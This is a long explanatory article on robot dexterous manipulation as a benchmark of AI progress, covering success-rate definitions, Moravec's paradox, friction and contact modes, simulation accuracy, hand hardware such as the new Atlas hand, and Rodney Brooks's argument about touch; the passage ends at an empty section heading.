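# Robotic manipulation as a measure of AI progress

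## What is dexterous manipulation, and why is AI judged by it?

Dexterous manipulation means moving or turning objects in a controlled way. In the strict sense, it means doing so with the fingers while still holding the object. People do it all day with keys, pens, buttons and cutlery, mostly without noticing, but robots have been slow to learn it. Because other areas of artificial intelligence have advanced so quickly, researchers and companies often treat robot dexterity as a test of how far AI has come. By late 2026, leading AI models could solve nearly all the problems in the hardest mathematics benchmarks, but nobody had shown a robot that a household could rely on to clean an unfamiliar kitchen.

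The kitchen half of that contrast is changing. In February, Rivière and Denain (2026) assessed the field for the research group Epoch AI in *Where Autonomy Works* and found robots unreliable on some of the subtasks of kitchen cleaning. In September, Huh, Gu and colleagues (2026) showed in *HomeBody* a humanoid robot tidying a kitchen it had never seen, directed by OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra. The robot gathered coffee bags, threw out spoiled milk and juice cartons and fetched medicine from a drawer, without training data from that room. But the demonstration covered only two tasks in one laboratory kitchen. Berliner Zeitung's *Dieser KI-Roboter räumt eine fremde Küche auf* reports the researchers' caveats that the finger motors overheat in long use and that the robot stands still while it waits for the model. Parts of the drawer video run at 14 times real speed.

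Figure, a Californian maker of humanoid robots, ran a wider test the same month in 30 homes that were new to its robot. The tasks involved living rooms, towels and beds, but no kitchen work. The robot finished the whole task in 237 of 420 attempts, or 56%, according to Леви's *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении*. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* notes that these are the company's own numbers and have not been independently peer reviewed.

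### The terms, with a key as the example

When a robot picks up a key from a table, turns it the right way round and opens a lock with it, each step is manipulation. The simplest hand for this is a gripper, which usually has two parallel jaws that open and close. A multi-fingered hand has several jointed fingers, and each can press on the key from its own side.

The difference between fingers and jaws matters when the robot picks up the key the wrong way round. Fingers can roll it over inside the hand, but jaws can only pinch, so the robot has to swing its arm around or put the key down and pick it up again. Bicchi (2000), in *Hands for Dexterous Manipulation and Robust Grasping*, calls putting an object down and picking it up again regrasping, and notes that it takes time and that an irregular object may have only a few positions in which it will stay still on a table.

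A degree of freedom is one independent way in which a joint or mechanism can move. A simple gripper has one, since its jaws only open and close. A key in free space has six, three for its position and three for its orientation. Bicchi gives the roboticist Kenneth Salisbury's classical result that a hand needs nine to bring an object to any pose within its reach. Restraining an object completely takes at least three hard fingertips. If the fingertips may neither roll nor slide, each needs three degrees of freedom to follow its own contact point as the object moves through three-dimensional space. The result holds only under those assumptions about contact, which people constantly break by letting objects slip a little under their fingertips.

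The program that controls the robot's joints is called a policy. A learned policy turns what the robot senses, such as camera images and joint angles, into its next movements. Researchers test a policy by running trials. Each trial is one attempt at the task, starting from a reset state (key back on the table, lock closed) and ending in success, failure or time-out. The success rate is the share of trials that meet a stated definition of success.

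Results depend heavily on that definition. If success means an open lock, a robot that picks up the key, turns it correctly and then misses the keyhole has failed. Task progress gives partial credit and would record most of the job as done. Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, tried this task among other household challenges. Its *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) reports that the company's policies averaged a 52% success rate and 72% task progress. Rivière and Denain add that the robot was about five times slower with the key than a person, and that Physical Intelligence did not show that the skill transfers to other locks. In the videos the robot orients the key without looking at the keyhole, which suggests to them that the company trained it on those particular locks.

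Researchers do not agree even on what counts as a successful grasp. Abuelsamen (2026), in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, surveyed 113 papers on learned control of multi-fingered hands. One counts a grasp as successful if the object stays 10 centimetres above the table for 20 seconds, while another requires only half a second in simulation. Only 70 of the 113 papers give the number of trials behind a reported success rate. Figure used a tighter definition in its home towel-folding tests, according to Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas* (2026). A fold counted only if the towel's four corners came within about an inch of each other in under three minutes, and a run failed if a human intervened for safety.

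### Holding an object and moving it in the hand

Roboticists distinguish restraining an object from manipulating it with the fingers. *Robotic Grasping and Manipulation*, a survey chapter that Abuelsamen credits to Bicchi, opens with this distinction and reserves the term "dexterous manipulation" for work done by the fingers rather than the arm. Abuelsamen writes that "a parallel-jaw gripper can hold almost anything and reorient almost nothing." Restraint is a static problem of whether the contacts stop the object from moving. Manipulation in the hand requires breaking contacts and making new ones while still holding the object, which complicates the physics of contact.

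By this standard, much of what companies call dexterous doesn't qualify. Physical Intelligence's *π0* (2024), which announced an earlier general-purpose policy, uses the word for robots with grippers folding laundry and assembling boxes. The company's robot that handled a key also had grippers, although it had to reorient the key without putting it down.

The gripper results are still impressive work. *Simple Hands*, a Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute project on cheap general-purpose grippers, starts from the fact that people can do a remarkable range of jobs with prosthetic hooks, tongs or tweezers. A robot with two jaws may therefore clear a table without demonstrating much about the use of fingers. A robot hand that spins a cube on its fingertips is dexterous in the strict sense, but it may be useless in a kitchen. Anyone who cites "dexterity" as evidence ought to specify which hand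 the robot used as well as which task it performed.

### Moravec's paradox

The habit of reading minds from hands is old. Bicchi retells a dispute in which Anaxagoras held that humans became the most intelligent of animals because they had hands, and Aristotle held that they had hands because they were intelligent. (Bicchi thinks later findings about human evolution favour Anaxagoras.)

The usual starting point for machines is *Mind Children* (1988), in which the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that computers could reach an adult's level on intelligence tests or at checkers with comparative ease, but that matching a one-year-old's "perception and mobility" was difficult and perhaps impossible. Researchers now call this Moravec's paradox. The passage does not mention hands, but roboticists have since altered it to fit their own problem. *Multi-Fingered Robotic Grasping*, a 2016 primer, prints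 the quotation with "perception and dexterity" in place of "perception and mobility".

Moravec's paradox has a strong and a weak form. The strong form is that tasks that are hard for people are easy for machines, and vice versa. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, states the weak form, which is that how hard a task is for people correlates at best weakly with how hard it is for AI. Erdil notes that computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s, but software didn't match people at outlining each cat in a photograph until the 2010s. The strong form would let us forecast which jobs machines will learn next, while the weak form would only give us a reason not to base such forecasts on our own experience.

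Moravec's explanation was evolution. He argued that the sensory and motor parts of the brain hold a billion years of experience of the world, while abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. "We are all prodigious olympians in perceptual and motor areas," he wrote, so we don't notice how difficult these skills are. Physical Intelligence gives the same explanation and adds that people cannot write their physical skills down as a program because they cannot inspect them. Even an expert violinist's instructions give a pupil little more than a starting point, and a robot is worse off than the pupil because it does not yet know how to hold anything.

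This seems right as an explanation of why people misjudge the difficulty. It is much weaker as a forecast, because the time evolution took to produce hands doesn't tell us how long engineers will need, and engineers can use a different method. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, published in AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan disputes the paradox's other claim, that reasoning is easy for machines. Moravec had in mind programs like STRIPS, which planned how to stack blocks, and such programs failed outside closed domains with fully specified rules. Narayanan also suspects that human reasoning depends on sensory and motor abilities that evolved earlier, in which case there may be no separate skill of abstract thought for a machine to learn. Language models that solve olympiad mathematics without ever having had a body are some evidence against this, though mathematics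 is closer to chess, with its fixed rules, than to running a company.

In explaining the paradox, Physical Intelligence puts more weight on "data sparsity", the idea that machines are bad at whatever nobody has recorded. Language models learn from the enormous amount that people have written down, but nobody posts instructions for moving an arm across a greasy pan, because everyone can already do it and no one could explain it. Video may not fill the gap. The roboticist Ken Goldberg says in Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can’t Survive in the Real World* that pictures of people doing things do not give the detailed motions, and that getting from two dimensions to three is generally very hard.

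If the shortage of data is the cause, robots should improve with more recordings of physical behaviour, and there is some evidence that they do. Physical Intelligence fine-tuned a standard image-and-text model, which had no robot pretraining, on the same household challenges. It succeeded at none of them and made 9% task progress, compared with 72% for the company's own model. Figure trained two policies on identical task data, but first trained one of them on a large collection of human behaviour. That policy succeeded in 56% of trials and the other in 9%, according to Infobae. Figure's collection is largely video from phones and wearable cameras, so the result also counts against Goldberg's doubt. Both companies ran the tests themselves, and their businesses depend on this view being right.

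Narayanan thinks Moravec's paradox may reflect which problems researchers choose to study. Nobody has tested the paradox, and a fair test would need a sample of all tasks, each scored for how hard it is for people and for machines. Many tasks are easy for both, such as playing tic-tac-toe or measuring an image's brightness, and programmers routinely handle thousands of them. Many others, like predicting stock prices or reading undeciphered scripts, are hard for both, and serious researchers mostly avoid them. Excluding both groups leaves the tasks where people and machines differ, which produces a negative correlation between human and machine difficulty.

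Narayanan's best evidence is computer vision, which was a standard illustration of the paradox until deep learning greatly improved object recognition around 2012 and 2013. The main ideas behind that breakthrough already existed when Moravec was writing. Narayanan concludes that the paradox gives false comfort about robotics, where a breakthrough could also come tomorrow. The selection argument seriously weakens the strong form of the paradox, but not the weak form. The gap between AI's performance at olympiad mathematics and at washing a dirty pan is real, however researchers came to be interested in it.

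### Three claims that people rest on dexterity

People cite robot hands as evidence that robots are becoming useful, that AI is becoming general, and that AI still lacks something basic. These are separate claims, but people often use a single video to support all three.

A robot's usefulness depends on its reliability, cost and speed in the place where it works, and may require very little dexterity in the strict sense. The best commercial example in Rivière and Denain's assessment is warehouse picking, where robots lift and move thousands of kinds of object. Roboticists they interviewed put reliability in such warehouses above 99%, but the work is simple and the building can be adapted to the robot. Robots are less proven in homes. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* notes that Figure itself does not regard general humanoid robotics as solved.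 Its rival 1X is taking orders for a $20,000 home robot, but owners can schedule a human expert to supervise it remotely during unfamiliar tasks. Frandino (2026), in *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?*, reports on a San Francisco company that is betting on humanoids for a home-cleaning service, but a business plan doesn't show customers how often the robot finishes without help.

The claim about generality needs more evidence. Physical Intelligence says its long-term goal is "artificial physical intelligence", meaning robots that will perform any task a user asks for. It describes its household challenges as a good test of generalist capability because an outsider chose the tasks and no earlier robot had done them. The point about task choice is fair, but the company fine-tuned its model with new data for each task, under nine hours for most of them. The result is useful support for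 the claim that a broadly trained model can learn a new manual task from modest data, but it falls well short of showing that a machine can do whatever someone asks.

Huh and colleagues' kitchen robot has the opposite limitation. Astra is a general model and needed no new training, but it only chooses among five ready-made skills, such as grasping or opening a drawer, and specifies where to use them. Other software works out how the arm moves. The system's generality is in its planning, so the experiment is poor evidence about dexterity. The relevance of either result to general AI depends on how one defines the term.

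People who think AI lacks something basic point to robots' failures. Scientific American compares language models to people who have read every book on sailing but never left dry land, and cites the AI researcher Yann LeCun's estimate that a four-year-old has seen 50 times more data than the biggest language models. The models may be missing something that no amount of text or video would supply, or they may just have had too little practice, in which case money will fix a good part of the problem. People in the field disagree widely about how long a solution will take. In 2025 Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said it was a few years away, while the roboticist Rodney Brooks put the first profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity more than ten years off.

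In a test by the non-profit RoboCurve, reported by Berliner Zeitung, Astra operated two robot arms. It put a red block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts and managed a trickier task in 2 of 20. A system with no grasp of the physical world should have done worse with the block. The results fit a shortage of practice at fine movement better, but forty attempts, reported third-hand, are not enough to show which diagnosis is right.

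## Why is handling objects hard for a machine?

A robot can move a mug only by pressing on its surface. The resulting forces follow rules simple enough for a school physics lesson, but those rules change whenever a finger touches the object, slips or lets go. Turning an object around in the hand involves all three.

### Friction and a 0.3 kg mug

A fingertip can push on a mug's surface but can't pull on it. The two surfaces repel each other when they touch, and the force drops to zero as soon as a gap opens. *Contact Models in Robotics* (Le Lidec, Jallet and colleagues, 2023) expresses this as a rule that the pressing force at a contact and the speed at which the surfaces are separating can't both be positive. A robot therefore has to bring a mug closer by getting a finger behind it or through the handle, or by squeezing it from both sides and using friction.

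Friction has a limit. Under Coulomb's law, the usual approximation for dry surfaces, the sideways force F at a contact cannot exceed the pressing force N times a coefficient of friction μ, which depends on the two materials:

F ≤ μN

Two surfaces in contact stick as long as the sideways force needed to stop them from sliding is below μN, the coefficient of friction times the force pressing them together. Friction then supplies just enough force to hold them in place. If more than μN is needed, the surfaces slide, and friction stays at μN and opposes the motion.

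Suppose two fingertips pinch a 0.3 kg mug from opposite sides, and the coefficient of friction is 0.5. Gravity pulls the mug down with about 2.9 newtons. Friction at each fingertip can support up to half the force with which it presses, so each must press with at least 2.9 newtons to hold the mug. If the mug is wet and the coefficient falls to 0.25, each must press with 5.9 newtons, or 10.8 if the mug also contains a quarter of a litre of coffee. A camera doesn't show the coefficient of friction and may not show the coffee, so a robot that cannot feel slipping has to press harder than it probably needs to, which could damage a ripe tomato though not a mug. Two hard fingertips also leave the mug free to rotate about the line between them, so a third is needed to restrain it fully.

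### How contact changes the equations

At any moment, a contact is in one of three states. If the surfaces are apart, the contact force is zero and they move freely. If they stick, their relative motion is zero and the friction force must be solved for. If they slide, the pressing force determines the size of the friction, and the motion must be solved for. Huang, Cheng and Mason explain in *Efficient Contact Mode Enumeration in 3D* that the states of all the contacts together, called the contact mode, determine which equations of motion apply.

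The switch from one set of equations to another can be abrupt. In the example, fingertips pressing with 3.0 newtons hold the mug, but at 2.8 newtons they drop it. Control methods that rely on a small change in force producing a small change in motion work badly at that point. Le Lidec and colleagues also point out that the problem is circular. The state of a contact depends on how the contact point moves, the motion depends on the forces, and the forces depend on the state. A program therefore has to find the right equations and solve them at the same time.

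Even exact equations sometimes don't determine what happens. When several fingers hit an object at the same instant, nobody generally knows the order of the impacts, and Halm and Posa note that different orders can lead to different outcomes. They add that this is common in ordinary robot tasks. Abuelsamen repeats Bicchi's older example of a rigid rod sliding on rough ground. In some positions the equations have several solutions, and in others they have none.

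The number of possible contact modes grows exponentially with the number of contact points. Each fingertip can be apart from the object, sticking to it or sliding on it, so five fingertips have 3⁵ = 243 possible combinations. If the finger pads and palm also touch the object, making ten contact points, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049.

These totals include some combinations that cannot occur, because a rigid object's contacts constrain each other. Northwestern University's textbook page *12.1.3. Multiple Contacts* shows a hexagon that can shift but not turn, touching two fixed points. Only four of the nine combinations can occur, and a well-placed third contact leaves one, in which the hexagon cannot move. *Passive Static Equilibrium with Frictional Contacts and Application to Grasp Stability Analysis* (2018) uses the same constraint to reduce the count for two-dimensional grasps. For a single object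 in three dimensions, *Contact Mode Guided Motion Planning for Quasidynamic Dexterous Manipulation in 3D* (2021) reports that there are usually 50 to 400 combinations, few enough for a planning program to list.

These counts are also too low, because "sliding" covers many states. According to *Dynamic On-Palm Manipulation via Controlled Sliding* (2024), an object in two dimensions can slide only left or right at each contact, but in three dimensions it can slide in a continuum of directions.

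Rigidity also does much less to limit the possible combinations of contacts when a hand is involved. Huang and colleagues simulated a box resting on a table at its four corners and found that only 10 of the 16 combinations of touching and separating were possible. When they simulated a hand with three fingers and a thumb touching a football in twelve places, all 4,096 combinations were possible. Their program needed about 0.03 seconds to add the sticking and sliding versions for the box, but it ran for more than an hour on the hand, and they give no total.

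The number of possible combinations helps explain why engineers had trouble writing finger movements down as rules. A robot may not need to consider thousands of cases before it moves a finger, since people don't and most of the combinations will never come up in a given task. But according to Abuelsamen, engineers could use the classical theory of grasping only to judge whether a given grasp would hold, not to work out what the fingers should do next, and researchers turned to learned policies for that.

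### Forces the hand cannot command

A robot hand's motors turn its joints, but the force at each contact also depends on what the object and the other fingers are doing. This makes a mug hard to handle even for the Allegro hand, the one researchers use most, which has 16 joints while the mug has only six degrees of freedom.

The hand around the football has 11 joints and 12 contacts. The force at each contact has three components, one pressing and two sideways, for a total of 36. Even with a motor on every joint, the hand could set only 11 quantities, and friction and slight deformations of the surfaces would determine the rest. The palm, for instance, has no finger joint of its own to press with. Salisbury's nine-joint hand avoids the problem by touching the object only with its three fingertips, so it has nine joints to control nine force components.

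Le Lidec and colleagues show that different sets of contact forces can produce exactly the same motion, for instance when two fingers squeeze harder against each other. Camera images of the object therefore don't show how hard the robot is squeezing, or how close each finger is to slipping. Often this doesn't matter as long as the object goes where it should, but it does with an egg, which breaks if squeezed too hard.

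### The hidden object and the downward palm

Even the object's position is hard to see because the hand blocks the view, especially as the fingers close and make contact, when seeing the object would help most. Abuelsamen describes two opposite responses. DexPoint, a learned control system, keeps the camera and adds computed points for the hand to its three-dimensional picture of the scene. Yin and colleagues removed the camera and had a robot hand rotate objects using 16 touch sensors that register only contact or no contact.

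People working inside a cupboard or behind a washing machine also rely on touch instead of sight. Robots mostly can't do this yet. In February, Rivière and Denain found that no robot had attempted to connect the cables inside a PC case, where space is tight and the view is poor, although robots had plugged cables into ports on the outside. They also quote the man who set the household challenges that Physical Intelligence attempted. He called using a key "a crazy hard precision skill especially without any force sensing."

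Gravity makes handling an object even harder when the palm faces down. With the palm up, a finger can move to a new hold while the palm carries the weight. With the palm down, the fingers have to carry the object and turn it at the same time. Whenever one of them lets go, the others must make up the lost friction or the object falls. *Visual Dexterity*, a project that Abuelsamen surveys, calls turning an object "much easier" with the hand underneath it.

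But when another project, AnyRotate, tested a hand in six orientations, performance was lowest with the thumb pointing straight up or straight down, not with the palm facing down. A robot that turns a cube on an upturned palm has shown less than one that does it in any orientation, so the hand's orientation matters when judging a video.

### Cloth, cables and food

Six numbers describe a key's position and orientation, but no such short list exists for a crumpled shirt, whose shape changes each time the robot touches it. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) says that rigid-body models are good enough for picking up and placing rigid objects, but that cloth, cables, food and soft tissue need models of how the material deforms. These models also need the stiffness, damping and friction of the particular sponge or garment, which someone has to measure.

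Robots do worse at laundry as the garments get more awkward. Rivière and Denain report that Physical Intelligence's robots succeeded with 95% of T-shirts and shorts and 75% of harder items like jeans, according to the company's own figures. An inside-out T-shirt took a robot about twenty times as long as a person. Cables are similarly difficult because they twist and sag between the gripper and the plug. The Chinese battery maker CATL claims that its humanoid robots insert connectors on flexible cables with 99% reliability at human speed. That would be a notable exception, though in a factory arranged for the purpose.

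Softness can also make an object easier to handle, because a robot that grips a napkin a centimetre from the intended spot still holds it. DYNA Robotics ran a robot for 24 hours on more than 850 napkins with a 99.4% success rate and no human help. Napkins are flat and all alike, which suggests that much of the difficulty with clothes comes from their varied shapes and starting positions rather than from softness alone.

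Unlike clothes, food changes as a robot handles it. An onion falls into pieces when it is cut, and a steak keeps cooking while the robot looks for the tongs. Rivière and Denain found robots that could make an omelette or grill meat, but people had peeled and cut the grilling robot's ingredients, and no general-purpose robot had made pasta or a salad.

### Twenty steps in a row

Most useful jobs take many steps. If a robot succeeds at each step 95% of the time and failures are independent, it will complete a twenty-step task about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). At 99% per step, it will complete the task about 82% of the time. To finish nine times in ten, it needs a success rate of about 99.5% at every step. A robot can therefore perform very well in a ten-second clip and still be of little use for washing an evening's dishes.

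However, failures are rarely independent. They may cluster in the same runs, for example because the light is bad or the dishes are greasy, and then the other runs go better than the formula predicts. If every failure fell in the same 5% of runs, the robot would finish the whole task 95% of the time. Errors can also build on each other. A plate that lands slightly crooked in the rack makes the next plate harder to place, so the chance of success at the next step falls below 95%. Robots that learn by copying people are prone to this.

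Retries usually change the success rate more. If the robot notices every failure and can retry each step once with the same odds, each step succeeds 99.75% of the time and the whole task 95% of the time, up from 36%. If one failure in five is final, because a glass has broken, for example, the whole task succeeds about 79% of the time. A robot that doesn't notice its failures gets no benefit from retries.

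Some of the systems that Rivière and Denain assessed seem able to recover from their mistakes. Figure's package-sorting robot sometimes struggled during an uncut hour on a conveyor belt, but recovered each time without a long interruption. Physical Intelligence's robot often failed on its first try at tidying a bedroom, yet they still rated the task as validated in the laboratory. In cooking, the timing makes many errors impossible to undo. For tidying and laundry, where little breaks, noticing and fixing a mistake may well matter more than a few extra percentage points of first-try success.

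### Why navigation came first

Robots that move around have done better commercially than robots that handle things. Rivière and Denain found robots delivering food in several cities, moving goods through warehouses and inspecting underwater pipelines, while most handling tasks remained in the laboratory. They attribute the difference mainly to tolerance for error. A robot can cross a room 10 cm off course and still arrive, but a hand that reaches 10 cm to one side of a glass will miss it or knock it over. A gripper that opens to 10 cm has a margin of 1.5 cm on each side of a 7 cm glass. A robot that drifts in a corridor can also steer back before it touches anything.

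These robots often navigate in much harsher places than a kitchen, but those places leave plenty of room for small mistakes. One commercial underwater vehicle works in open water at depths of up to 300 metres, and NASA's Ingenuity helicopter flew 72 times in the thin air of Mars without a pilot, since radio signals took minutes to arrive.

Navigation has its own unsolved problems. Wheeled delivery robots still get stuck, occasionally in the middle of a road, and companies run them only in small zones. The comparison is also a little unfair to manipulation, because several of the household tasks also require the robot to move around, while none of the navigation tasks requires much handling. Still, it seems right to me that manipulation is physically harder because it tolerates less error. A 10 cm error that doesn't matter in the navigation task ruins the manipulation task.

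### Simulated contact

According to Rivière and Denain, simulation also carries over to real robots more reliably for navigation than for manipulation. Many researchers train robot hands in simulated physics, where practice is quick and nothing breaks, but errors in simulated contact can become errors in the policy.

Real contact forces come from atoms repelling each other and from microscopic bumps that catch and deform as surfaces slide. *A Tutorial on Complementarity-Based Contact Models for Robotics* (Beker, Geist and colleagues, 2026) explains that nobody can calculate these forces at the scale of a robot. Simulators instead reproduce the effects of contact by keeping solid objects from passing through each other and making them lose energy when they rub.

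Physics simulators advance in small jumps of time, so simulated bodies can end up overlapping. Nvidia's Isaac Gym, the most common simulator in Abuelsamen's survey, simulates one widely used robot hand in steps of 1/120 of a second. A fingertip closing at 10 cm per second travels 0.8 mm in that time, so it can be inside a mug before the program next checks for contact. Pushing it out in a single step can produce a violent jolt. To avoid this, simulators usually remove only part of the overlap at each step, for example half, as Beker and colleagues describe.

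Developers also allow some overlap deliberately. According to *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts* (2021), they must choose between perfectly rigid contacts, which take a lot of computation, and contacts that give way like a stiff spring, which need very small time steps. Many simulators soften the contacts to save time, and *CLASH* (2026) notes that this inevitably lets bodies sink into each other. How far they sink under a steady load depends on the chosen stiffness. A soft contact can be more realistic for a rubber fingertip, as *Physical AI* points out, but only if its softness matches that of the actual rubber.

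Some simulators also misrepresent friction by replacing the round limit on sideways force with a four-sided one, which Le Lidec and colleagues show makes friction stronger in some directions than in others. Others let sliding objects push on each other across a small gap. One model satisfies all the contact laws, but it is difficult to solve.

Grasping exposes these weaknesses more than walking does because it involves many lasting contacts, all close to slipping, on an object much lighter than the hand. Abuelsamen describes a test in which Erez and colleagues closed a simulated hand around a capsule and measured the largest time step at which the grasp still held in each of four simulators. These time steps differed by a factor of 500. MuJoCo, which the testers had written, did best, though they acknowledged that better tuning might have helped the other simulators. By contrast, when Le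 Lidec and colleagues simulated a four-legged robot walking on flat ground, its speed was nearly the same with every contact model they used.

Trial-and-error training can make a small flaw in a simulator worse, because the policy keeps whatever behavior earns a reward. *Physical AI* warns that a policy can come to depend on objects that overlap, false forces from numerical jitter, or contacts that stick when they should slide. Such a policy will score well in the simulator but fail with real objects.

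Researchers are still mostly guessing how much of the gap between simulated and real hands comes from contact, because none of the 113 papers in the survey reports how far a simulated fingertip sinks into an object while gripping it. In one experiment that Abuelsamen cites, the policy from the most accurate simulated model grasped the real object in 8 of 10 attempts, and the policy from the least accurate model in none. But when researchers have traced a failure to its cause, the cause was usually the robot's perception or its motors.

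## Is the hand itself the limit?

A robot that drops a key may have a bad hand or a bad policy, and the two failures look the same on video. If the hand is at fault, a better policy won't help much until engineers build better fingers or sensors.

One way to test this is to have a person control the same robot remotely on the same task. If the person succeeds, the hand was good enough and the policy was the problem. A failure is harder to interpret because the operator usually can't feel what the robot is touching.

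### Joints, muscles and touch in the human hand

Engineers usually count four degrees of freedom in a human finger. The knuckle has two, because it bends and moves sideways, and the two joints beyond it have one each. With the thumb, the whole hand has more than twenty. These aren't all independent, since most people can't bend the last joint of a finger without bending the middle one too.

The muscles for a strong grip are in the forearm and pull on the finger bones through tendons that cross the wrist. Smaller muscles in the palm help with finer movements. The fingers can be thin and light because they don't contain any of these muscles.

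The skin of the hand is also full of sensors. Brooks, in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, cites research by Roland Johansson of Umeå University, who found about 17,000 sensitive touch receptors in the hairless skin of one hand, with about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. The four kinds differ in how large an area they cover and whether they respond to steady pressure or to changes. One kind picks up the faint vibration of an object starting to slip, so a person can tighten their grip before dropping it. Other sensors in the muscles and tendons measure stretch and tension.

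Robot skin is much coarser than human skin. *DexSuite* (Houssaini, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot touch pad with a 12 by 32 grid of sensing points, 2 mm apart. The pad has 384 points on a strip about 6 cm long, while a single human fingertip has well over twice as many receptors.

### Tendons or motors in the fingers

Some robot hands copy the forearm arrangement. IEEE Spectrum's *Inexpensive, Durable Plastic Hands Let Robots Get a Grip* describes iHY, a three-fingered hand with artificial tendons that run from the fingertips to a motor in the base. The motor tightens the tendons to close the fingers around an object, and the rubbery joints spring back when the tendons go slack. The fingers bend wherever the object doesn't block them, so they fit its shape without a program controlling each joint.

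A hand meant to move objects around needs more control than that. The Shadow hand, a well-known research design, has 24 joints, of which it can drive 20 independently, and its motors sit in a bulky forearm. Robonaut 2, a humanoid built for work in space, needs 16 finger motors for a hand with 12 degrees of freedom. It needs the extra motors because a tendon can pull but not push, so moving a joint both ways takes a second tendon or a spring.

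Tendons allow slim fingers with strong motors behind them, but they stretch, wear out and rub against their guides. This friction makes the force at the fingertip differ from the force at the motor, so the hand is harder to simulate and to control by feel.

The alternative is to put a motor at each joint, as in the Allegro hand, so that each joint follows its own motor closely. But a motor small enough to fit inside a finger is weak, and a stronger one makes the finger thick and heavy. Both designs have been expensive. In 2023 an Allegro hand cost about $16,000 and a Shadow hand more than $100,000.

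Factories have mostly avoided the problem by using simpler hands. Brooks notes that engineers developed the parallel-jaw gripper in the mid-1960s and that it is still the dominant robot hand. The German company Schunk sells more than 1,000 varieties of it. Writing in September 2025, he thought nobody had made jointed fingers strong, robust and long-lasting enough for industrial work.

### Why Atlas has no little finger

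Makers of humanoid robots disagree about how much of the human hand to copy. In July 2026, 1X introduced a hand with 25 degrees of freedom. This autumn, Boston Dynamics, the maker of the Atlas humanoid, introduced one with 13 degrees of freedom and no little finger.

*How Atlas’ Four Finger Robot Hand Gets Superhuman Grip and Control* (Lee, 2026) quotes an October IEEE Spectrum article in which Alberto Rodriguez, Boston Dynamics' director of robot behavior, says, "Hands are a ruthless design trade-off." According to the magazine, fitting everything a hand needs into human dimensions makes it very fragile or very expensive, and probably both. The magazine considers such hands useful only for research and demonstrations for now.

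Atlas's previous hand had two fingers and a thumb, with seven degrees of freedom in all. Karl Price, one of its designers, said in an interview with Boston Dynamics that the company had not copied the human hand because Atlas has to lift heavy objects and every extra finger is another part that can break. The hands have to stay in one piece if the robot hits a table or falls on them.

The new Atlas hand has a thumb with four degrees of freedom and three fingers with three each. Pplware's *Por que motivo a nova mão do robô humanoide Atlas não tem* reports that the thumb can slide along the other fingers and pinch against any of them. The old hand was for gripping objects, and the new one can also turn them. A fifth finger would have needed three more motors, which would have added cost and bulk and made breakdowns more likely.

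To see what a hand with four fingers would lose, the company's chief technology officer had engineers tape their little and ring fingers together for a day and report what they couldn't do. They decided that the extra finger wasn't worth it. The test was informal but sensible, because the two taped fingers work as one, giving each engineer a four-fingered hand with a human brain and sense of touch. If a person can do a job that way, the lack of a little finger doesn't explain why a robot fails at it.

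Boston Dynamics also built its Atlas hand without tendons. According to *Boston Dynamics отказалась от мизинца и создала четырёхпалую кисть для Atlas* (2026), the hand uses sealed electric motors of one type, and no cable crosses a joint. Pushing on a finger turns its motor, and Infobae's *Este robot humanoide mueve las manos como un humano* (2026) explains that a knock therefore moves the joint instead of loading the gears. Pressure sensors cover the fingertips and palm.

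The company accepted a larger hand in return, about the size of a big human hand and somewhat stronger than an average one. Some coverage says it can carry over 45 kg, but Pplware traces that figure to the previous hand, which carried a loaded mini-fridge. The new hand is supposed to be about as strong as the previous one.

Mynet's *Boston Dynamics, Atlas'ın yeni ellerini tanıttı* reports that in the launch video Atlas moved two golf balls around in one hand autonomously, but a remote operator helped it use a drill. With that help, the robot held the drill steady, pulled the trigger and changed the bit. This is good evidence that the hand is physically capable of the work, but no evidence that Atlas could do it without the operator.

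### Brooks's argument from touch

Brooks thinks today's humanoids need a better sense of touch more than they need better fingers. He has built robots for decades, including the humanoids Baxter and Sawyer, which his company Rethink Robotics sold to factories. He also has a stake in the question, because his current company makes wheeled warehouse robots and investors have asked why they should fund it if humanoids will soon take over the work.

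He begins with the commercial case for humanoids, which is that they will do any manual job without changes to the workplace. That requires hands about as capable as a person's. Engineers have failed for more than 60 years to produce such skill with mathematics and geometry, so companies now hope that a system can learn it from large amounts of data. That method worked for recognizing speech, labelling images and generating text.

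Brooks replies that none of those systems learned from raw signals. Speech programs first cut a recording into frames of about 25 milliseconds and split each into frequency bands. Image programs used convolutional networks, which imitate part of the brain's visual system and detect the same pattern anywhere in a picture. Language models receive text already divided into words and pieces of words.

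Much of this preparation came from older technologies for sending speech, pictures and writing over distances. Telephone engineers, for example, had worked out which parts of a voice a listener needs. But there is no established way to record a touch, store it and play it back to someone else, so engineers don't know which parts of the touch signal a robot should learn from.

Brooks cites two videos from Johansson's laboratory as evidence that touch matters. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, the researchers have anesthetized her fingertips. She tries several times to pick a match out of the box, fails to pick up one that has fallen on the table, goes back to the box, fumbles a match into position and lights it. This takes her four times as long, even though she can still feel the rest of her hand and the forces in her muscles.

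Current training data contains almost none of this information. Brooks points to Figure and Tesla, which were planning to train their humanoids on video of people at work. He thinks recordings made by remote control are not much better, and quotes his colleague Benjie Holson on their weaknesses. Operators get no feedback about force at the robot's wrists, can do little with its fingers beyond opening and closing them, and have no sense of touch. Holson guessed from videos that the resulting robots were accurate to 1–3 cm, which is enough to fold a towel.

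Brooks's second objection is about what the robots learn. A policy reacts from moment to moment, while people often seem to follow a plan, such as finding the match head before turning the match, and adjust it by touch as they go. He thinks a dexterous robot would have to learn both the plan and the adjustments.

He bases his forecast that the first profitable humanoids are more than ten years away on this argument, and he calls the idea that they will replace people in manual work within decades "pure fantasy thinking". He does expect plenty of robots called humanoids in fifteen years, many with wheels instead of legs and a lot with two-fingered grippers.

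### How well the argument holds up

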